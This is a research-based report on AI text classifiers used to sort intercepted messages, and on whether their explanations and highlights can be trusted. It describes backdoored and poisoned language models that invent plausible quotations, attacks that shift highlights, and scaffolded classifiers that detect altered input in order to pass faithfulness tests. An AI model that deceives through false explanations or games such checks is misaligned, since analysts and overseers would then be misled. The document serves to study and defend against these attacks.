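One training example in ten was poisoned. Before the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded, while accuracy on clean texts stayed between 84% and 97%. The table gives the share that still succeeded after the check, for whichever kind of trigger then worked best.

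| Dataset | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Types of question | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| News topics | 50.3% | 1.0% |

The exception is when Qwen classifies news articles that contain the natural-sounding sentence. On the same dataset, 1% to 10% of attacks with the other triggers survived. Mistral had no such problem with the sentence, so Liu and Zou attribute the failure to how Qwen generates explanations. Three older detectors did much worse, missing more than half of the attacks in most tests.

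The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. But according to the paper's appendix, each detector's cut-off for this comparison was set on the same clean texts used to measure false alarms, which guaranteed a rate of no more than 5%. An agency would have to set the cut-off on old messages, and it might not suit new ones.

Backdoors would be harder to catch in triage than in these experiments, because a target's backdoor would make the model pass over a message, and systems normally show reasons only for messages they select. To catch the backdoor, an agency would have to request and check a reason for every message it was about to discard. At a false alarm rate of 3.7%, checking a million messages a day would give analysts about 37,000 more to review, on top of the roughly 10,000 that the classifier in the earlier example selects. The check seems more practical for a smaller collection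 already narrowed by sender.

### When the attacker also trains the explanation

The attackers in these tests had changed only the labels. Liu and Zou then trained Qwen on the news articles to give a plausible explanation with the wrong label. When the cut-off was set to reject 10% of clean texts, 69% to 92% of the attacks passed the first check, depending on the trigger.

For such cases, they designed a second check, Unsupported Groundedness, which runs on texts that pass the first:

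1. It asks the model for a label and up to two exact quotations, and confirms that the quoted words occur in the text.
2. It asks the model to classify each quotation alone, then the quotations together. If they support the label, the model should give the same label again.
3. It removes the quotations and asks for a label for the rest. If the quotations were the reason, the label should change.
4. It splits the article into as many as five parts and classifies each one. A short trigger can affect only the part that contains it, so the other parts should still get the correct topic.

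The check counts the inconsistencies in a text and flags the text if the count is unusual compared with clean texts. It makes up to 12 calls to the model per text, and clean articles needed about nine or ten on average.

The check helped, but at the same 10% rejection rate, 46% to 63% of the attacks still passed. When Liu and Zou allowed it to reject 20% of clean texts, 43% to 51% passed. About half or more of the attacks also passed when at least one quotation was exact, so malformed quotations were not the cause. Liu and Zou concluded that the check can help decide which texts people should review but can't serve as an automatic barrier.

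The test of this kind of attack covered only one model and one dataset. News topics may also be an easy case for the attacker, since an article about a technology company's profits contains plausible evidence for both business and technology. An invented reason for calling a bomb threat irrelevant might be harder to support with quotations.

### Why an exact quotation may not be the reason

Checking that the quoted words occur in the text rules out invention, but it doesn't connect the words to the decision.

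Suppose a supplier has planted a backdoor that makes a model select every message mentioning the village of Dara. Someone from the village writes, "Is the road to Dara open? My brother was at the protest." The model selects the message and quotes "My brother was at the protest". The quotation is exact, and an analyst would probably find it a sensible reason. But the model selected the message because it mentions Dara. It would have selected the question about the road on its own, but not the remark about the protest.

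This can happen because giving a label and finding a quotation are separate tasks. In Liu and Zou's prompts, the model gives its label first and then finds words to match it. A model without a backdoor can also pick the passage that best suits an answer it reached on other grounds. The quotation can even include the trigger. If the whole message about Dara were highlighted, an analyst would see the trigger without recognising it as the cause of the label.

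Removing the quoted words and asking the model again gives better evidence. In this example it would expose the problem, because the model would still select the message. But a model that quotes words it did rely on can fail the same test. If a message contains two separate threats and the model quotes one, it will still select the message because of the other.

The model answering these follow-up questions is the one under suspicion. If the supplier had also trained it to select remarks about protests, its answers would still be that the quotation supported the label, even though the name of the village had been enough for it to select the message. An agency could put the quotation to a second model from a different supplier. That model could assess whether the words justify selecting the message, but not whether they caused the first model to select it.

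## Changing the highlights by changing only the text

A target of collection who can't influence the supplier or the training data still controls the wording of their own messages. If neither the agency's model nor its display has been rigged, the most that rewording could do to the highlights of a selected message is make them fall on innocuous words, so that the analyst dismisses the message as a false alarm.

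Someone who understood a classifier well enough to steer its highlights could probably keep it from selecting the message at all, which is safer. Steering the highlights makes more sense if the agency selects messages by the recipient's address and uses a classifier only to mark words for the analyst. It also makes more sense in a long document, because an analyst will read all of a short message like "the attack will be tomorrow" wherever the highlights fall, but may read only the highlighted passages of a forty-page report.

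### Why highlights can move when the label doesn't

The label depends only on whether the score is above the threshold, and different word contributions can add up to the same score. In the toy message, which scored +1.5, "attack" added 2.0 and "tomorrow" added 0.5. Swapping those contributions would give the same score. The toy classifier's weights are fixed, so a sender can't shift credit from one word to the other by changing "will be" to "is". In a neural network, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so a small change elsewhere in the message might shift the credit.

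Researchers often measure the shift with the correlation between the attributions before and after the change. It is 1 if the pattern stays the same, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and negative if they tend to be opposites. The gradient method described earlier gave "attack" 0.8, "tomorrow" 0.2 and the other three words 0. If "attack" and "tomorrow" swapped values, the correlation would be 0.25.

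The correlation doesn't measure whether the newly marked words look innocent. It would fall just as far if the strongest shading moved from "attack" to "bomb", which would not help the sender.

### Searching for synonyms that move the highlights

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, automated the search for such changes. Their program resembles TextFooler, which looks for synonyms that change a classifier's label, but it keeps the label and changes the attributions:

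1. It blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the attributions move. The words with the largest effect come first in the steps that follow.
2. It collects 15 close synonyms for the first word and discards those that are a different part of speech. It leaves very common words such as "the" alone.
3. It tries each remaining synonym and rejects any that changes the label. Of the rest, it keeps the one that moves the attributions furthest from the original pattern.
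4. It goes on to the next word until it has replaced the permitted share of the text, which was at most 40% in the experiments.

The researchers tested the program on news topics, short film reviews, long film reviews, real and fake news, and Yelp ratings. For each dataset they trained three older kinds of network and three transformers, the family that includes BERT. They generated explanations using plain gradients, integrated gradients and, for models that had them, attention weights.

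In one example, the program replaced three words in a news item about an American air base in Romania: "location" with "places", "Romania" with "Rumania" and "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The classifier still labelled the item as world news, and its confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new attributions was −0.07. The third replacement shows a weakness of the method, because the program counted "Clinton" as close enough to "Rumsfeld" to be a synonym, although the item now names a different politician.

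The attributions in that example came from integrated gradients, which mostly resisted Wang and colleagues' hidden second network but do not resist changes to the text itself. Neither gradient method was clearly harder to manipulate with one kind of model than with another. The attention weights of transformers were somewhat harder to change, although in BERT the later layers were easier to disrupt than the earlier ones.

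The full program moved the attributions further than replacing random words with random synonyms did, on every combination of dataset, model and explainer. The researchers then randomised one step at a time. The program worked almost as well when it took the words in random order but still chose the best synonym. When it took them in the right order but chose synonyms at random, it worked only slightly better than full randomness. So most of the attack's strength comes from checking the new attributions after each trial replacement, which a surveillance target can't do.

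Ivankay and colleagues assume that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations, and so conclude that the explanations are not faithful. That assumption is questionable, because if the classifier relied on different words after the change, a faithful highlight would have to move too. A correlation can't show whether the classifier relied on different words or only the highlight changed. Deleting the newly marked words and checking whether the label changes would test this more directly.

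### Replacements that fit the sentence

Choosing synonyms without regard to context produces some strange sentences. In one negative film review, the program changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", presumably because "press" can also mean newspapers.

A follow-up by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), took the replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. The model produced "hit the delete key", which is more natural than the version with "newspaper" and lowered the correlation further, to −0.05 instead of 0.6.

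Each attack's score is the change in the attributions divided by the change in the text, so a high score means that a small edit changed the highlights a lot. For most models and explainers, the new method scored 30% to 50% higher than the old one when the change in the text was measured by meaning, and 50% to 150% higher when it was measured by how unnatural the text had become. The two methods took about the same time.

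However, a word that fits a blank may not keep the original meaning. In an article about Intel, "introduce a chip" became "launch a specification". In a sports headline, "the week" became "the playoffs". A news classifier gives the same label either way, but a substitution could mislead someone who has to act on a secret message. For example, "Friday" fits the blank in "the attack will be ___" as well as "tomorrow" does.

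### LIME's highlights change without any help

LIME deletes words at random, so its attributions for the same text can differ from one run to the next. Burger and Chen measured this by varying the number of altered copies of each text from 1,000 to 7,000 and comparing the explanations with those from the default 5,000. On average, the explanations were 84% similar for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and only 72% for film reviews, which are much longer. An attack on LIME has to change the highlights more than this random variation does.

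Their own attack keeps the highest-ranked words and replaces less important ones around them. This would suit a sender who needs to keep a particular word. In one description of symptoms that included "joint pain", changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place in LIME's ranking to eleventh.

The table shows how many of LIME's top-ranked words stayed top-ranked after the attack, with ranges covering three models. The attack could replace up to a tenth of the words in a text, or up to three words if the text was short.

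| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | Unchanged text, LIME run again | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 words | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |
| Symptoms | 29 words | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| Tweets | 11 words | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |

On film reviews, about 4.1 of the top five words stay in the top five when LIME is run again on the same text, and about 3.7 stay after the attack, so an analyst would still see most of the words that mattered. On film reviews and symptoms, random replacements changed the highlights hardly more than rerunning LIME did. On tweets, they changed the highlights nearly as much as the attack did, but three replacements are more than a quarter of an 11-word tweet.

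Burger and Chen also tried the attack on 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. Human moderators may rely on highlights when they review such tweets. In one tweet about liberals and Israeli Jews, the attack changed "think" to "thinking", a word the tweet already contained. "Thinking" rose from fifth to first in the ranking of highlighted words, while "liberals" fell to second and "israeli" fell from third to fourth. This is close to what a surveillance target would want, since the top word is now harmless, but a moderator who saw the top two words would still see "liberals".

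Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the smallest change to a text that would alter LIME's explanation by a set amount. In one list of symptoms, changing a single word, from "really sick" to "truly sick", lowered the similarity of the explanations to 49%. Their search combines and mutates promising versions of a text. It reached the 50% threshold on half of the 20 symptom descriptions they tried, compared with 22% for the older search.

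A similarity of 49% sounds like a different explanation, but the measure gives great weight to the first word. It is called rank-biased overlap:

similarity = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (share of the top d words that both lists contain)

The sum runs over every depth d, starting with the first word alone. With p = 0.5, as in this test, the first word determines half of the total. If only the first two words swap places, the similarity falls to about 0.5. The reported 49% may therefore reflect little more than such a swap, in which case an analyst would still see the same two words highlighted.

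*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) showed that other measures exaggerate in other ways. It compared LIME's explanations of a complaint about heartburn before and after "vomit" was changed to "puked" and "a lot" to "a lots". "Heartburn" ranked first both times, but the similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

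One common measure counts the words that both explanations contain, so it treats "vomit" and "puked" as different. By that measure, with a 50% threshold, the attack on descriptions of symptoms succeeded 98% of the time. When Burger and colleagues gave credit for synonyms, the rate fell to 8%, and on tweets it fell from 88% to zero. The success rates under rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 hardly changed, at 24% for symptoms and 40% for tweets. In another example, "headaches" remained the top word even under the strictest threshold, though by then the text had deteriorated so far that it described the patient as "assuming headaches".

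Rewording a text without trying to affect the highlights usually changes them little. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) found that swapping in ordinary synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back, flipped an explanation in 2% to 3% of cases. Deleting words flipped it in 83% of cases for BERT-type models and 20% for larger language models. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing 200 film reviews lowered a score for the consistency of BERT's explanations from 0.110 to 0.095, a small but statistically significant change. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing left most of the top five items in place under one attribution method for language models.

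### Inserting a sentence that the model may extract

An extracted rationale gives the sender a different opportunity, because the model decides from the extracted passage alone:

label = C(z × x), where z = R(x)

The extractor R labels each word or sentence in the text x with a 1 or a 0. The classifier C receives only the parts labeled 1. R is meant to leave out irrelevant or misleading text, so that C never processes it.

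*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence at the beginning or end of texts from five datasets. It compared an ordinary BERT model, which uses the whole text, with VIB and SPECTRA, two models that extract a rationale. Inserting random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered the models' scores by only about one or two percentage points.

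They also wrote sentences intended to mislead the models. For example, they might add "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. This sentence isn't about the beer, so it shouldn't affect the label. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after they added such sentences. For the task of finding an answer, it shows an F1 score from 0 to 100 instead.

| Task | Ordinary model | VIB | SPECTRA |
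|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage support a claim? | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Is an answer correct? | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On beer reviews, the ordinary model lost 34.3 points and ended up less accurate than a program that always gives the more common label, while SPECTRA lost only 5.7. On hotel reviews, though, the ordinary model lost 20.2 points, compared with 34.8 for VIB and 43.2 for SPECTRA. A model that loses less isn't always more accurate under attack. The ordinary model still found answers more accurately than VIB or SPECTRA when attacked, because it had started so far ahead.

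The difference between beer and hotels seems to come from the choice of words. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences about a car into the hotel reviews and recorded how often VIB extracted the adjective. It extracted "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time but "old" or "new" only half the time. The extractor had learned to select words about cleanliness even when they described a car. In the beer reviews, VIB extracted "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

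For triage, this suggests that the extractor tends to pick an inserted sentence that uses a suspicious word in a harmless sense. Suppose a long letter contains "the attack will be tomorrow" and "our attack was hopeless on Saturday", which is about a football match. The extractor might pick the football sentence. A good classifier would then label the letter irrelevant, and no analyst would see it or its highlight. A poor classifier, such as the toy one, would give the football sentence 2.0 − 1.0 = +1.0 and select the letter. The analyst would see a remark about football and probably take it for a false alarm. The highlight would be faithful, because the decision was based on that sentence, but it would draw her attention away from the sentence about tomorrow's attack.

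This second outcome happens only if the extractor picks the wrong sentence and the classifier misjudges it. The experiments don't show how often that would happen, because Chen and colleagues were trying to make models give the wrong label.

The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. VIB's score for finding answers fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The researchers suspect that the models had learned where evidence usually appears in their training texts.

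Marking the relevant passages in the training examples, as an agency might have its analysts do to improve extraction, made the problem worse in these tests. When VIB judged whether an answer was correct, training on human-marked passages raised the match between its rationales and the human ones from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of inserted sentences that VIB extracted from 35.8% to 58.7%. On all three datasets where the researchers tried this training, VIB lost more accuracy under attack with it than without it. VIB may have learned what marked passages tend to look like, and the inserted sentences may have resembled them because they imitated the wording of the question.

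The researchers made the extractor harder to fool by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text as decoys and teaching it to avoid them. When VIB checked claims against passages, this training reduced its loss under attack from 5.2 points to 0.6. With human-marked passages, the loss fell from 8.8 to 3.9. VIB now extracted the real evidence and left out the inserted sentence in 65% of cases, up from 32%. The decoys were unrelated to the subject of the texts but still helped against sentences tailored to it, so an agency could train its extractor this way without knowing what its targets will write.

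### Moving the passage while keeping the label

In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for words to insert into a text that would change the passage extracted as the rationale without changing the label.

Their program needs full access to the model. It starts with placeholder words in five positions, usually five words in each, and uses the model's gradients to find better ones. It replaces a word if the change shifts the rationale further while keeping the predictions steady. One version aims only to make the extractor drop the words it chose before, while the other aims to make it choose only the inserted words. The program finds one set of words for a whole dataset, so an attacker who once had access to a model could reuse them in any similar text.

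The researchers tested the attack on five rationale models across five datasets, and it disturbed the rationales of every model. In beer reviews, the models often extracted commas, full stops or other meaningless fragments, and one model did so in 57% of the affected reviews. Neither replacing an older text encoder with BERT nor training on human-marked rationales solved the problem.

They also compared their inserted words with handwritten sentences like those Chen and colleagues used. The table gives the results for SPECTRA on beer reviews. An F1 score from 0 to 100 measures the match with human-marked rationales.

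| Inserted text | Accuracy | Match with human-marked rationales | Share of inserted text extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words found by the program | 91.7% → 91.1% | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51% |
| Handwritten sentences | 91.1% → 76.9% | 38.3 → 37.0 | 15% |

The handwritten sentences often changed the decision but barely moved the highlight, while the program's words did the reverse. A surveillance target can write sentences but has no access to the gradients, so the handwritten results in the second row are closer to what a target could achieve.

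Making a classifier's labels harder to manipulate doesn't necessarily protect its highlights. Zhang and colleagues trained one of the models on manipulated texts to make its predictions more stable, both for film reviews and for the task of judging answers. The attack still shifted the rationales about as much as before, and in one film-review test it shifted them more. An agency that has hardened its classifier against rewording would therefore have to test the highlights separately.

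But the words that the program found would make a poor disguise. They form strings such as "yet coincidentally first as given", and some are fragments of words or runs of exclamation marks. Nonsense was enough for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to show that an attacker could make users distrust a model. An analyst who saw nonsense highlighted in a letter would have reason to look more closely.

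### Working without seeing the highlights

The programs that replace words need new highlights after every trial. To replace four words in a 45-word news item, the first program by Ivankay and colleagues computes about 105 explanations, one with each of the 45 words blanked and 15 for each of the four replacements. With LIME, every explanation takes thousands of queries, and the attack by Burger and Chen usually took three to ten minutes per text. An agency shows its highlights only to its own staff, so a target would have to run such a program on a substitute model and hope that the changes carry over to the agency's model.

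Attacks designed for one model carry over to others to some extent. Ivankay and colleagues altered texts to mislead one combination of model and explainer, then tried them on other combinations. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these texts lowered the correlation between the original and new highlights by 0.4 more than random synonyms did. None was nearly as effective as a direct attack. The words that Zhang and colleagues found also affected models other than those they were designed for, but less strongly, and these models extracted fewer of the words.

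The substitute models were trained for the same task as the model under attack, as in Sultana and colleagues' tests of paraphrases. A surveillance target would also have to guess which explainer the agency uses to produce its highlights.

Ivankay and colleagues also tried an approach that needs no queries during the attack. They ran their program on half of the test texts, noted the replacement it chose most often for each word and applied this list to the other half. The list lowered the correlation of the attributions there too. However, they had built it by attacking their own models with texts of the same kind. The replacements could also be conspicuous. In film reviews, the most frequent replacement for "movie" was "cinematographic".

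Even a successful transfer would usually only move the highlights at random. That might be enough in a long, mostly innocent document, where they will tend to land on harmless words. It is less promising in a short message. LIME's top words also mostly stayed at the top, even when the attacker could see every result.

Putting the highlight on a passage chosen in advance is harder. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) did something similar with time series, such as sensor readings, changing the prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original. But its attack could adjust each number slightly, and a writer can't adjust words that finely. The nearest equivalent for text is the version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that draws the rationale onto the inserted words, but it needs the model's gradients and produces nonsense.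 None of these experiments tried to draw the highlight onto a natural, innocent sentence while the model still selected the text for its real content.

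## How analysts use highlights and how agencies can check them

A misplaced highlight does harm only if the analyst believes it. Researchers have found that highlighting evidence affects people's willingness to accept a model's mistakes, and that the effect depends on what the display shows.

### Spotting a model's mistakes

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested coloured highlights on 63 students, who judged whether language models had answered arithmetic and reading questions correctly, with at most two minutes for each answer. Some students saw answers with highlights that linked each fact to its place in the question, and the others saw answers without highlights.

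With highlights, the students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised 84% of the right answers as right, up from 79%, but only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong, down from 72%. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect most real models to meet that condition. A triage system may not meet it, since in the earlier example only one in 112 selected messages was relevant. If the students' results carried over, highlights would make analysts take more false alarms seriously.

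Word shading had no such effect in a master's thesis by Yao (2026), *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. Participants judged whether short news items were true, then saw a model's verdict and judged again. When the model was wrong, about 61% of final judgements matched its verdict, with or without SHAP shading. Some participants had already made the same mistake before seeing the verdict, so 61% overstates the model's influence.

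Written explanations seem more persuasive than extracts from the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

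| Supporting information | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers detected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people who read explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. The instructions described the explanation as a check by a different AI, which may have made it more convincing. The paragraphs came from a simple word search and weren't chosen to support an answer, so a model that picks its own supporting passages might mislead people more.

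*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation was inconsistent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations can help. This seems most likely when they make a mistake easier to see.

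People read the evidence if it is easy to open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three opened none.

### Professionals and intelligence analysts

The experiment closest to triage is reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group saw the verdicts and short reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group did not. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly labeled harmless, with a plausible but false reason.

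Analysts who saw the false verdict and reason missed 46% of these malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups accepted the mistake at similar rates, 54% and 48%.

Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so they had grounds to trust it. They recognised 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's reason from that of its verdict. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

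People may also trust a model too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of military AI that found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when an operation could cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion.

No published experiment appears to have tested how intelligence analysts respond to misleading highlights in text. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali and colleagues, 2026) tested analysts on images. *SmartBook* (2023) had ten analysts try an AI report-writing tool and examined whether they found it usable and trustworthy, but not whether it led them into errors.

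In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants 50 news articles and questions about a poison gas attack in Syria. Those with an AI tool wrote better assessments under time pressure. The tool highlighted names, places and dates, but it also searched and summarised the articles, so the highlights may have contributed little.

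Analysts could be more sceptical than students because they expect deception, or less careful because they have thousands of messages to read. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, argues that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments that sound authoritative, but it reports no experiment.

### Trusting a model because of a misleading explanation

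An agency may also use explanations to decide whether to adopt a classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that explanations can badly mislead this decision. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

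Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
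| First explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Second explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's decisions in 97% to 99% of cases. An explanation can leave out race and still predict the decisions if it uses facts closely related to race, such as a postcode. Similarly, a list of village names might predict most decisions of a text classifier that actually relies on dialect.

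Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. The explanations were sets of rules for the whole model, so the results may not apply to highlights on single messages. In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. An agency evaluating a classifier should therefore ask its own questions instead of accepting the supplier's summary.

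### What Directive 203 asks of an analyst

A US analyst who uses a highlighted message in a report has to follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive and approved the standards again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive covers finished analysis, so it doesn't regulate triage, and it doesn't mention AI.

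It requires analysts to describe what affects the credibility of their sources, including access, motives, possible bias and "possible denial and deception". Denial means hiding information from an adversary, for example by using a code word, and deception means misleading the adversary.

A highlight can help the analyst find a passage to cite. If it is faithful, it also helps her describe how the system selected the message. It doesn't show whether the sender was in a position to know what he wrote about, or whether he expected an agency to read the message. For example, highlighting "nikah" in Naseer's email would not have shown whether there was a bride.

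Analysts must also explain how uncertain their judgements are. In the directive, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The toy classifier gave "the attack will be tomorrow" a probability of 0.82, but an analyst can't report on that basis that an attack is "very likely", because 0.82 is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the message is relevant. Even that estimate may be far too high, since fewer than 1% of the messages selected in the earlier example were relevant.

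Finally, under the directive, analysts should give plausible alternative explanations and significant evidence against a judgement. Highlights usually mark only the words that raised the score, so they would leave out "goalkeeper" in a message about a football team's attack. Other contrary evidence is outside the message. For example, MI5 had Naseer under surveillance and did not see him with a woman.

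### Removing the highlighted words

An agency can test a highlight by changing the text and running the classifier again. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examine two common tests. The first removes the highlighted words, and the second keeps only those words:

comprehensiveness = P(whole text) − P(text without the highlighted words)

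sufficiency = P(highlighted words alone) − P(whole text)

P is the model's probability for the label it gave the whole text. Higher values are better in both tests. The table shows the results of both tests for two toy classifiers from the first section, both of which highlight "attack". The honest one relies mainly on "attack", while the other relies on "tomorrow".

| Text | Honest classifier | Classifier with a false highlight |
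|---|---|---|
| "the attack will be tomorrow" | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "the will be tomorrow" | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| "attack" | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Removing "attack" makes the honest classifier drop the message, and "attack" alone is enough for the classifier to select it. The highlight's comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, and its sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.82 = −0.09. The other classifier's highlight fails both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of −0.55. Liu and Zou's second grounding check applies similar tests to a language model's quotations.

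A scaffolded model, which treats altered inputs differently from real ones, can pass both tests. Suppose the supplier of the dishonest toy classifier adds a detector for damaged text. The model still bases its scores for complete messages on "tomorrow", but it gives "the will be tomorrow" a low score because a word is missing, and "attack" a high score because it is a lone highlighted word. These two scores make the highlight look faithful.

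Hsia and colleagues built such a model for film reviews, using BERT to detect the altered texts. This raised the comprehensiveness score of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's predictions or highlights on complete reviews. Even highlights on random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME's highlights scored without the trick. The researchers wanted to expose weak tests and did not try to deceive LIME or SHAP, but their success makes it more plausible that a scaffold against those tools would work on text, because it would also have to detect missing words.

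Gaps left by deleted words also cause problems with models that nobody has manipulated. A model trained on complete sentences may react unpredictably to "the will be tomorrow", so a lower score could reflect the broken grammar rather than the loss of "attack".

Natural replacements avoid much of this. A complete sentence such as "the meeting will be tomorrow", like the rewritten copies in *LIME-LLM*, makes the dishonest classifier apply its real rule. The classifier still selects the message, which reveals that the highlight was false. In place of the second test, the inspector can keep "attack" and write different sentences around it, such as "the attack was last year".

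The inspector needs several replacements for each word, in case one of them is itself suspicious, and someone has to check that the new sentences make sense. This work is practical for a few hundred messages before an agency buys a classifier, and perhaps for important messages afterwards, but probably not for 10,000 messages a day.

### Reading a sample of unselected messages

Deletion tests examine only messages that the system selected, so they can't show how many it missed. The main check on evasion is to have someone read a random sample of the messages the system did not select.

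Suppose an analyst reads 3,000 such messages and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of all unselected messages were relevant, the probability of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the unselected messages are relevant. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

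Even 0.1% of 10 million unselected messages is 10,000. If only 100 were relevant, the sample would have a 3% chance of containing any of them. To lower the upper bound to 100, analysts would have to read about 300,000 messages and find nothing relevant. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, compared with 50 hours for the smaller sample.

An agency can learn more from the same effort by sampling messages that are more likely to be relevant. Suppose 50,000 messages scored just below the threshold. If a random sample of 3,000 of them contained nothing relevant, the whole group would probably contain no more than about 50 relevant messages. But a message disguised by a good paraphrase or code may score far lower, so the agency should also keep sampling from the rest.

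The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every relevant message. Someone who found Naseer's wedding email in a random sample would probably have believed it was about a wedding. If readers recognise only one relevant message in five, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 50,000 messages in 10 million. Nobody knows the recognition rate for codes that the agency has not discovered.

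The agency can at least measure how often readers recognize known disguises by planting some examples in the sample. It should also hide the classifier's verdict from the readers. If they missed relevant messages as often as Bono's analysts missed malicious emails, the upper bound would be about 18,500 messages if they could see the verdict and reason, compared with 12,000 if they couldn't.

Sampling also has a cost for privacy, because staff read thousands of messages from people whom nothing connects to a threat.

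### Comparing the other checks

The remaining checks target different manipulations, so a weak result on one says little about the others.

| Check | Can catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model from another supplier | Backdoors, and wording that fools only one model | Codes and paraphrases that fool both | More computing and more false alarms |
| Unusual attribution patterns | Words replaced to change a label | Agreed codes, and models built to deceive | Many extra queries per message |
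| Exercises in which staff play the target | Euphemisms, padding and rewording | Disguises that staff don't think of | Time of skilled staff |
| Control of suppliers and training data | Scaffolds, poisoned data and rigged highlights | Anything senders do with wording alone | Slower purchases and fewer suppliers |
| Selection by contacts | Any disguise in the wording | Senders with no known contacts | Surveillance of innocent contacts |

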